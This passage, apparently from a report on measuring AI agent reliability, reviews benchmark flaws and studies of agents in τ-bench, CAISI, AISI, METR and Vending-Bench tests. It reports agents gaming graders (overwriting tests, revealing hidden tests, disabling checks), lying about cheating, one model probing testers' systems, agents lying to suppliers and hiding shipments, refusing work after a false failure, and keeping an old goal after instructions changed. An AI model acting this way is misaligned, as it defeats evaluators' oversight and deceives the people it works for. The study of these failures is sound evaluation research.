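Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on the airline part of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the agent's tool returned.

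Without the flawed tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test understated the models' capability by about half.

The increase itself is weak evidence for this. The dropped tasks make up half the test, so the average pass^5 on them must have been

$$2 \times 20.8\% - 40.0\% = 1.6\%.$$

Removing the half of a test's tasks that agents almost never pass consistently will nearly double the average score, whether those tasks are flawed or just hard. The evidence that the tasks were flawed is the researchers' task-by-task account of what was wrong.

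The new average also doesn't show how the models would do on a repaired test. If their pass^5 on the repaired tasks were $r$, their score on all 50 would be $(40.0\%+r)/2$. That is 40% if the repaired tasks are as easy as the others, but 30% if $r$ is 20%. Finding out would require correcting the tasks and running the models again.

The search was also much more likely to find errors that lower scores. It began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. The rubric required the model judges to stop unless the benchmark had recorded the run as a failure, so they could not find bad work that the grader had accepted.

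In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked whether agents that passed τ-bench tasks had also behaved properly. They ran three models four times on each task and used GPT-5 as the judge. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The table shows the results for the airline tasks.

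| Model | Success rate | Clean successes only | pass^4 | pass^4, clean successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The corrections from one audit of the airline tasks nearly doubled average pass^5, while those from the other cut GPT-5's pass^4 by more than half. The two sets of corrections can't be combined because the studies used different runs and mostly different models.

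Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that passed but in which the judge had found a policy violation, and they confirmed the judge's finding in about 94–95% of them. This check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Their rule is also strict, because misstating a policy to the customer disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. Where the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

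A few passes were accidental. The simulated customer confirmed an action that would have made the agent fail, but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out.

### Graders that reward doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returns empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the empty-reply agent passed, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the grader checks that the database has stayed the same. The grader therefore gives the same mark to an agent that reads the policy and declines the request as to one that crashes at the start.

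Measuring pass^k makes this problem worse. The empty agent does the same thing on every run, so its pass^5 is also 38%, well above the 20.8% that the 13 models averaged on the full test. Some of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept may have the same weakness. In 13 of the 25, the customer is told to push for something the policy forbids, so an unchanged database may often be the correct result.

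Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist with two main conditions. The first is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The second is that the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of ten popular benchmarks violated the first condition, and seven violated the second.

In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. The researchers estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points, the largest drop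 that 13 broken tasks could cause.

Testers can find many such faults without transcripts by running an empty agent, which should fail, and a known correct solution, which should pass. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes replaying recorded τ-bench runs through the grader. A successful run passed again, but failed once the researchers corrupted a single database entry or changed the required answer. This shows that the grader checks the content of the agent's work, although an empty run still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. The study also found that one of τ-bench's scaffolds ends the run if the agent writes a badly formed tool call, while another lets it continue, so whether this error makes the agent fail the task can depend on the scaffold.

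### A setup with errors in both directions

Princeton University found faults of both kinds in its own setup for GAIA, the general-assistant test in its reliability study. Agents could reach the correct answers in three ways:

- The file with each task's input also contained the answer, and the agent had access to the directory where the file was stored.
- The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, so an agent could tell which test it was taking.
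- Copies of the answers were online, and the researchers found many cases in which an agent went straight to one of them.

Agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a software component. They could open files in restricted folders but had no equivalent way to write them. The researchers fixed these faults and the leaks at the same time, so the new results don't show how much each had changed the scores.

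Such errors would make the score misleading even if they cancelled out in the average. If an agent looked up ten answers and failed ten spreadsheet tasks it could otherwise have solved, its average would be right, but those twenty results would misrepresent what it can do.

### How often agents cheat

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI say an agent cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, even if it breaks no stated rule. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the solution, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the grader without doing the task.

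| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | At least 4.8% |

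In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request designed to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an unlimited stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

These rates are averages over several models. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five SWE-bench tasks, 1% of its 498 runs, by disabling checks or writing code tailored to the tests. It found no such passes for the other four models. Differences this small don't change a score much, but they could change the order of two closely matched agents. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench task, and none guessed correctly.

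CAISI's figures come from older models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, every model tested tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. One model, given a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

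Evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. NIST describes research that tested models on impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating concentrated on the tasks that matter most can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

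| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | It would have failed these runs without cheating |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Its other runs are a fair guide to these |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – | It would have passed these runs without cheating |

Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

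METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. This figure is the most relevant one for users who need the work done as instructed, because a run that only fools the grader is no use to them. The model's ability may be higher, since without a shortcut it might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR could test this by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, as METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

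Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not affect its conclusions.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

An agent can do the intended task honestly and still produce work that its user wouldn't accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed agents' code. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions.

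If that proportion applied to the whole benchmark, a score of 60% would mean that about 30% of the patches were ready to merge. Many of the rejections were for poor readability or failure to follow the project's standards, which automated tests usually don't check.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents could not revise their patches in response to reviewers' comments, as a human programmer normally would. The study therefore measures the work agents deliver without reviewer feedback, and a second round might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

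Test suites also sometimes reject correct solutions, according to automated audits cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026).

### Whether the route matters

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use. A success that depended on some feature of the test may disappear with a different scaffold or environment. They are responding to the objection that "a win is a win", which holds that succeeding through an unexpected shortcut is itself a sign of capability and that testers shouldn't dictate how agents work.

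The objection is strongest where the shortcut would also work outside the test. An attacker who wants to take a server offline doesn't care whether the agent exploits the intended flaw or floods the server with random data. CAISI ruled that flooding is cheating, which makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can exploit software flaws, but a company worried about outages should count it as a success. By contrast, an agent that reads the answer in a task's input file is using a shortcut that won't exist on the job. An agent could disable a failing check on the job too, but the user would still have the bug.

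Rules against shortcuts can also be too strict. CAISI used to forbid agents on CVE-Bench from looking up any additional information about a flaw, although human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. It now allows this but still bans looking up ready-made attacks. It has also decided to run its coding tests without internet access, and to let agents in hacking tests use the internet only to install software and visit approved sites.

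How an agent fails also matters. On the sound airline tasks, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but customers who pushed for a forbidden refund, credit or upgrade succeeded about four times as often with GPT-4 Turbo. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, and the pass rate doesn't show it.

### Whether model judges can do the reading

People can't read every long transcript, so large audits depend on language models as judges. Critics object that someone then has to evaluate the judges. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that even imperfect judges provide useful evidence at a reasonable cost.

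Results from Kirgis and colleagues show why people still need to check the models' labels. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, and the researchers rejected 12 of those flags. Dropping every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed almost half of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, and the researchers rejected nine of those flags. Human judgments also differ. An earlier audit by Amazon researchers found 24 flawed tasks, but only 20 of them were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues found.

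How much to trust a flag also depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share $\pi$ of runs contain it, and the judge flags a share $r$ of those runs and a share $f$ of the others, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on how common the behaviour is. If a judge catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, about 95% of its flags are correct when half the runs contain the behaviour, but only about 5% are correct when 0.3% do, as with successful cheating on Cybench. This helps explain why Cao and colleagues could confirm nearly all their judge's flags, and why it was important that CAISI had people check each case of successful cheating before reporting it. Accuracy also depends on the judge's task. Advani found that model judges were poor at spotting false claims of success.

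Asking an agent whether it cheated can't replace an audit. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and said it was wrong in fewer than half of cases. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms because nobody routinely reads the transcripts that the judge didn't flag. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor recognises new methods. An auditor can read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but ruling out rare cheating takes a large sample.

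## Tests of agents that run without a fixed end

To calculate a pass rate, a grader has to inspect the result when the task is over. The task of running a shop or maintaining a program has no end, so the agent never makes a final submission. A tester can stop the run after some period and count it as a pass if nothing has gone wrong, but the score then depends mostly on the length of the period. For example, an agent that has one unrepaired failure every 200 hours on average would complete 96% of eight-hour shifts without one, but only 43% of weeks and 3% of months.

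If the chance of such a failure is constant, as in the half-life model, the agent is certain to fail eventually. A failure rate that declines during the run only delays this, unless it declines very fast. It is more useful to measure how often the agent fails, how long it takes to recover and how much damage it does.

### Failure rates, survival and recovery

The simplest measure is the number of failures per hour of operation. If a company's agents work for 1,000 hours in total and fail five times, they fail once every 200 hours on average. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, borrow the engineering terms failure rate ($\lambda$) and mean time between failures, which is $1/\lambda$ if the rate is constant.

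Five failures are too few for a precise estimate. If failures are independent and the rate is constant, the number of failures in a given time follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number runs from $m_L$ to $m_U$, which come from the same kind of calculation as the intervals for The Last Ones:

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{4}\frac{e^{-m_L}m_L^{\,i}}{i!}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{5}\frac{e^{-m_U}m_U^{\,i}}{i!}=0.025.$$

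The solutions are 1.62 and 11.67 failures per 1,000 hours, or one failure every 616 hours and one every 86 hours. An operator would plan very differently for the two ends of this range.

| Chance of no failure in | One failure per 616 hours | One per 200 hours | One per 86 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| A week | 76% | 43% | 14% |
| 30 days | 31% | 3% | 0.02% |

An agent that runs for 1,000 hours without failing could still have a failure rate as high as one per 334 hours. This limit is the rate $\lambda$ that solves $e^{-1000\lambda}=0.05$, using the same 5% cut-off as for agents that never succeeded. Showing with the same confidence that an agent fails at most once per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure.

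Adding up hours treats 1,000 agents that each work for one hour as equivalent to one agent that works for 1,000 hours. This is correct only if the failure rate stays constant throughout a run, and one-hour runs provide no evidence about the failure rate at hour 900.

A survival curve doesn't need this assumption. It gives the share of runs still working after each length of time. The difficulty is that testers usually stop some runs while they are still working, and nobody knows when those would have failed. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

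$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs fail at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ runs were still going just before. Suppose that one of five runs fails on day 20, the tester stops a working run on day 50, another fails on day 80, and two are still working on day 100. The estimated chance of lasting 100 days is $\frac45\times\frac23$, or 53%. Counting the stopped run as a success would give 60%, and counting it as a failure would give 40%.

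Time to recovery matters because an agent may fail and then resume useful work. An agent that works for 200 hours between failures and takes two hours to recover is working 99% of the time. If recovery takes 50 hours, the agent is working only 80% of the time.

Severity is the damage each failure does. Suppose four of the five failures cost $10 each and the fifth costs $5,000. The agent then loses about $5 per hour, almost all of it from the $5,000 failure. If a test missed that failure, the estimated loss would be only 4 cents per hour.

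### How agents failed at running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, built a simulation for this kind of work called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that had a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and tell a second agent to restock the machine. None of these jobs is hard. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model's context included only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. Each model had five runs.

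The results are now history, since these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| | Average net worth at the end | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One human | $844 | $844 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The human was still selling when the five-hour session ended, so the 67-day figure reflects the time limit rather than a failure and isn't directly comparable with the other figures. The amount of money at the end can also be misleading. Only tool calls advanced the simulated clock, so an agent that never used a tool would have kept its $500, which is more than the average for four of the nine models. Sonnet's worst run sold nothing and still ended with more money than o3-mini's worst run.

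Most breakdowns began with a false belief about an earlier result. For example, a supplier confirmed an order and gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and asked the second agent to restock. The goods came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting until the next morning would have solved the problem, but the agents often looked for a bigger explanation.

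In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent stopped too early. After about 18 simulated days, it decided the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. It then refused to do anything more, although it had lost only $24. Gemini 1.5 Pro similarly concluded it was almost out of money when it still had about half its starting balance.

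Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. This could count as dozens of failures or as one failure from which the agent never recovered, so testers need to decide how to count before the test begins.

In o3-mini's worst run, the agent wrote that it was moving to the next day but didn't make the tool call to do so. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the limit ended the run. In use, an agent like this would keep costing money because it never stops on its own.

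In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. At message 1,081, it inferred from the date on an old delivery email that the goods had arrived, and it went on to make some sales. If the run had been limited to 1,000 messages, the failure would have looked permanent.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. With only nine averages, we can't rule out that a full memory contributed to some breakdowns, but it clearly doesn't explain most of them.

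HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* summarises a press report on a newer case of early stopping, in tests by Goodhart Labs that required Claude Fable 5.2 to do mental arithmetic. The model gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs when it had a tool it could have used as a calculator, and in 6 of 19 when it didn't. It hardly ever used the tool to cheat. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result needs repeating.

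### Vending-Bench 2 in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the message limit with a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers can now cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The table shows the standings in late September 2026, taken from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

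| Model | Average balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Complete breakdowns appear to have become rare among the best models. Andon Labs finds that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year. The published spreads also suggest that breakdowns are rare, since every model in the leaderboard's top ten has a spread below a fifth of its average. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, its spread would be more than a fifth of its average, whether the spread is a standard deviation or a standard error.

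Five simulated years without a collapse are still weak evidence about any one model. The model could collapse as often as once every 1.7 years, calculated by the same method as for the 1,000 hours.

Differences between the leading models now probably have more to do with business skill than with staying on track, so a low score no longer implies that the agent lost track of what it was doing. Andon Labs credits the best results partly to finding cheap suppliers and bargaining hard. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance.

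The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model, which for a year is $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380, well within the variation between runs.

In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of vending machines, and every restocking visit costs money. The paper gives a better idea of what a good score is by comparing the agents with a simple program that follows fixed rules for ordering and restocking. Four of the five agents did worse than the program. A comparison like this can reveal that an agent stayed busy all year without doing the job well.

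A high balance also does not mean that the agent behaved acceptably. In its September post, Andon Labs describes how Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, cut them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These actions raise the score, but a real company might lose suppliers or be sued over them. The testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so ordinary memory errors did not count.

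### Drifting from the goal

An agent can keep working competently but towards the wrong goal. The first study of this, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), found some drift in every agent it tested. The agents probably drifted because they copied patterns in their own history more as it grew longer.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a fund and must maximise profit, while messages from clients and colleagues press it to buy stocks with low emissions instead. Drift at step $t$ is

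$$GD_t = 0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that work against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1, and one that splits its money 80 to 20 scores 0.2. The measure describes the current portfolio, so an agent can return to 0 after a mistake.

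All the models except the old GPT-4o-mini had almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction and usually made the drift worse. The reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps.

This matters for long runs because an agent often works from a history it didn't produce, such as when operators switch to a newer model halfway through. A test that starts every model with a clean history can't find the problem. The evidence is limited because all the models in this experiment inherited the same 30-step history, and a different history might have had a different effect.

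In a harder version, the agent was supposed to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. Most models that took over late put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. But an agent that has the right goal and fails to sell the wrong stocks it inherited needs a different remedy from one that has adopted the wrong goal. Separate scores for new purchases and inherited holdings would distinguish the two.

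Operators also sometimes change an agent's instructions during a run. The researchers tested this by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Sonnet usually switched to the new goal when reasoning was on, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

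### Damage that builds up in the code

In the drift experiments, the trouble came mostly from the agent's history, but an agent can also damage what it is working on. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, and later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rework it repeatedly.

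At each checkpoint the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. Each checkpoint's tests include all those from earlier checkpoints, so a mistake continues to count until the agent fixes it.

No agent solved a whole problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the newest requirements at 28.1% of them, so in nearly half of the cases where the new features worked, something older was broken. A conventional test of each feature by itself would have missed these failures.

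Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in overgrown functions. A function $f$ with $CC(f)$ independent paths through it and $L(f)$ lines has the mass

$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{L(f)},$$

and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Take a program with one function of 25 paths and 100 lines, and 20 small ones of 4 paths and 25 lines. The masses are 250 and $20\times20=400$, so erosion is 38%. If the agent adds its next feature inside the big function, which grows to 35 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 51%. The new feature may work perfectly, but the next change will be harder.

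Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to finish. The share of checkpoints where the code passed the tests of its core functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Agents' code was about twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source projects, which got worse less often as they grew.

The fall in pass rates could be due to harder checkpoints or to flaws in the code the agents wrote earlier. A tester could separate these causes by giving some agents a clean, correct program halfway through and comparing their later results with those of agents that had to continue with their own code. The benchmark doesn't do this because it would no longer test the whole chain of design decisions, but the comparison would show how much the earlier flaws lower later pass rates.

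### Faults of the model and faults of the loop

The software around the model can also cause a failure. o3-mini mistakenly wrote out its tool calls as ordinary text, and the loop replied each time with the same general reminder to use its tools. If the loop had reported that it received no valid call, the problem might have ended 1,300 messages earlier.

It is just as hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for lost information. During compaction, the model may leave an important detail out of its summary, but the scaffold decides when to summarise and how much to keep. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, report that an agent publishing a phone app forgot where to find some login details, and a person had to help. To measure how much compaction contributes to such lapses, a tester could mention an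 account number early in a run and set a task that needs it after one, two and five compactions. The tester could then run the same task with the full history kept and compare the results.

Some failures have nothing to do with the model. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. Because the missing runs were mostly the hard ones, the models' success rates looked up to 15% too high. The researchers argue that an agent that can't finish a test because of such limits is itself unreliable. That is true for a shop owner, who loses sales whatever the cause, but it would be misleading in a comparison of models. Testers can report failure rates both for the whole system and for the model alone. If two of the five failures in 1,000 hours were outages, the whole system failed once per 200 hours and the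 model once per 333.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect breakdowns automatically. They gave 396 tasks to ten open-weight models and looked at which tools the agent had used in its last five steps. If $p_i$ is the share of those steps that used tool $i$, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

is 0 when the agent uses one tool five times, and $\log 5$, about 1.61, when it uses five different tools. The program reports a "meltdown" when entropy is high and has risen sharply. The most capable models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies.

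This measure misses simple repetition because an agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of 0. It may also flag good work. An agent repairing a program might search, read, edit, run a test and check a website in five consecutive steps, which gives the highest possible entropy. The high rates for capable models may therefore partly reflect varied work rather than breakdowns.

### What the remedies change

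There is little evidence that external notes, the most obvious remedy for lost information, help agents. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notebook whose contents appeared in the prompt at every step. On long tasks, the notebook made no difference to some of the ten models and made the rest perform worse. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread any of them.

Neither result is strong evidence about runs that last for weeks. Khanal's agents were limited to 120,000 input tokens per run, and notes take up tokens and steps that the agent could have used for the task. The agents also had little time to forget anything. In a run with many compactions, notes may be the only place where an old detail survives. A test with notes measures whether the agent writes down the right things and consults them, as well as whether it can do the work.

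Resets clear the history and start the agent again on the same environment. Like dividing a budget among short runs, this should help if the agent gets worse as its history grows, as in the experiments on self-conditioning. SlopCodeBench in effect resets the agent at every checkpoint, and the code still decays, so a fresh context doesn't prevent damage to the environment. When agents were given instructions about quality, their code started cleaner but decayed just as fast. With the instructions, each checkpoint also cost 12.1% more on average, and correctness was 2.3 points lower.

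A tester who resets the agent during a test needs to track both the time since the last reset and the age of the environment. For example, an agent that restarts every day may get through each day without failing while the shop it runs slowly goes into debt.

Repetition detectors end a run or alert someone when the agent keeps doing the same thing. In Khanal's main study, the harness stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. Stopping a run saves money, but then no one can see whether the agent would have recovered, so recovery times from such a test apply only to breakdowns that the detector missed.

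Repetition is also sometimes right. The agent that published the phone app spent 97.5% of its roughly $1,000 budget checking whether Apple had finished its review. Khanal's rule would probably have stopped it, even though it could only wait. A better solution is a loop that pauses the agent and wakes it when the answer arrives, which would remove the cost without changing the model.

A separate checker can compare the agent's beliefs with the environment. In Vending-Bench, a program that looked up the storage inventory before each restock would have caught the agent's false belief about deliveries. A language model that only reads the agent's messages is less likely to catch such errors, since judges of this kind were poor at spotting false claims of success in Advani's study.

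Checkers also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones when failures are rare, as in searches for cheating. If an agent fails once every 200 hours, and a checker inspects it every hour and wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time, there will be about one false alarm every 100 hours, or two for every failure. Staff may start to ignore the checker as a result. When false alarms are this common, the tester should report the number per hour alongside the failures, because both take up someone's time.

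### Why a simulated year is not a year of use

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year, with 8 to 16 messages per simulated day. An agent that answers customers in a busy shop could get through a day's messages in an hour. If failures depend on the number of actions rather than on elapsed time, the simulated year corresponds to a few weeks of such work. Testers should therefore report failures per message or per tool call as well as per hour.

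A simulation also changes only in the ways its designers planned. In Vending-Bench 2, prices, suppliers and weather vary, but the email program, the tax rules and the building's owner stay the same. Agents running real businesses have to deal with changes in those too, and some failures may take months to develop.

The agent may also know that it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press account of a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about how the benchmark sets demand. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners weren't real. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. The account doesn't establish that the suspicion led to the small orders. Still, a model that suspects every problem is a trick may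 do better or worse with real suppliers.

Long game-playing runs avoid some of these limits, because the game existed before the test and nobody designed it for agents. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Claude Plays Pokémon, a single long run in which people could intervene and observers judged the run by what the agent did. One run can show that an agent can get through a long game, but it provides little information about the failure rate, since $T$ hours without a failure only rule out rates above about one per $T/3$ hours. If the observers log each of their interventions, they can at least count interventions per hour.

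In every design, the length of the test limits the conclusions it can support. In the original Vending-Bench, all the main models used their tools much less after about day 120. A tester who stopped every run on day 60 would have missed this and recorded many of the better runs as healthy. The drift experiments, which run for 30 steps, and SlopCodeBench, which has three to eight checkpoints, have the same limitation. A low failure rate over the first month is evidence only about that month, so an operator who wants to leave an agent running for a year has to keep measuring after the test ends.

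## Evidence from real tasks and deployed agents

Companies already use agents for real work, and some researchers test them on it too. Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. The agent typically works with live services on one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when something unrelated to the tested ability blocks the agent, and the testers judge the result mainly by reading the transcript.

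### An agent that published an app

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the paperwork around the programming, such as obtaining certificates, putting a privacy policy online and filling in Apple's forms. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold, and had its own Mac virtual machine, email address and developer account.

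The researchers first did two dry runs that stopped before submission, and fixed the faults they found. In the main run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later, although its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had obvious formatting errors.

People intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues don't count four of these interventions against the agent. Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor login approvals, and a person has to approve an app's public release. OpenClaw also crashed once and needed a restart. Apple's rules would stop even the most skilled agent, and changing them would change the count without changing the agent's ability.

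The fifth intervention was due to the agent's own failure. While waiting for Apple's decision, it couldn't find the login details it had received earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found an access key in the expected folder and continued without logging in. It was able to get back into the account but had lost track of the credentials it already had.

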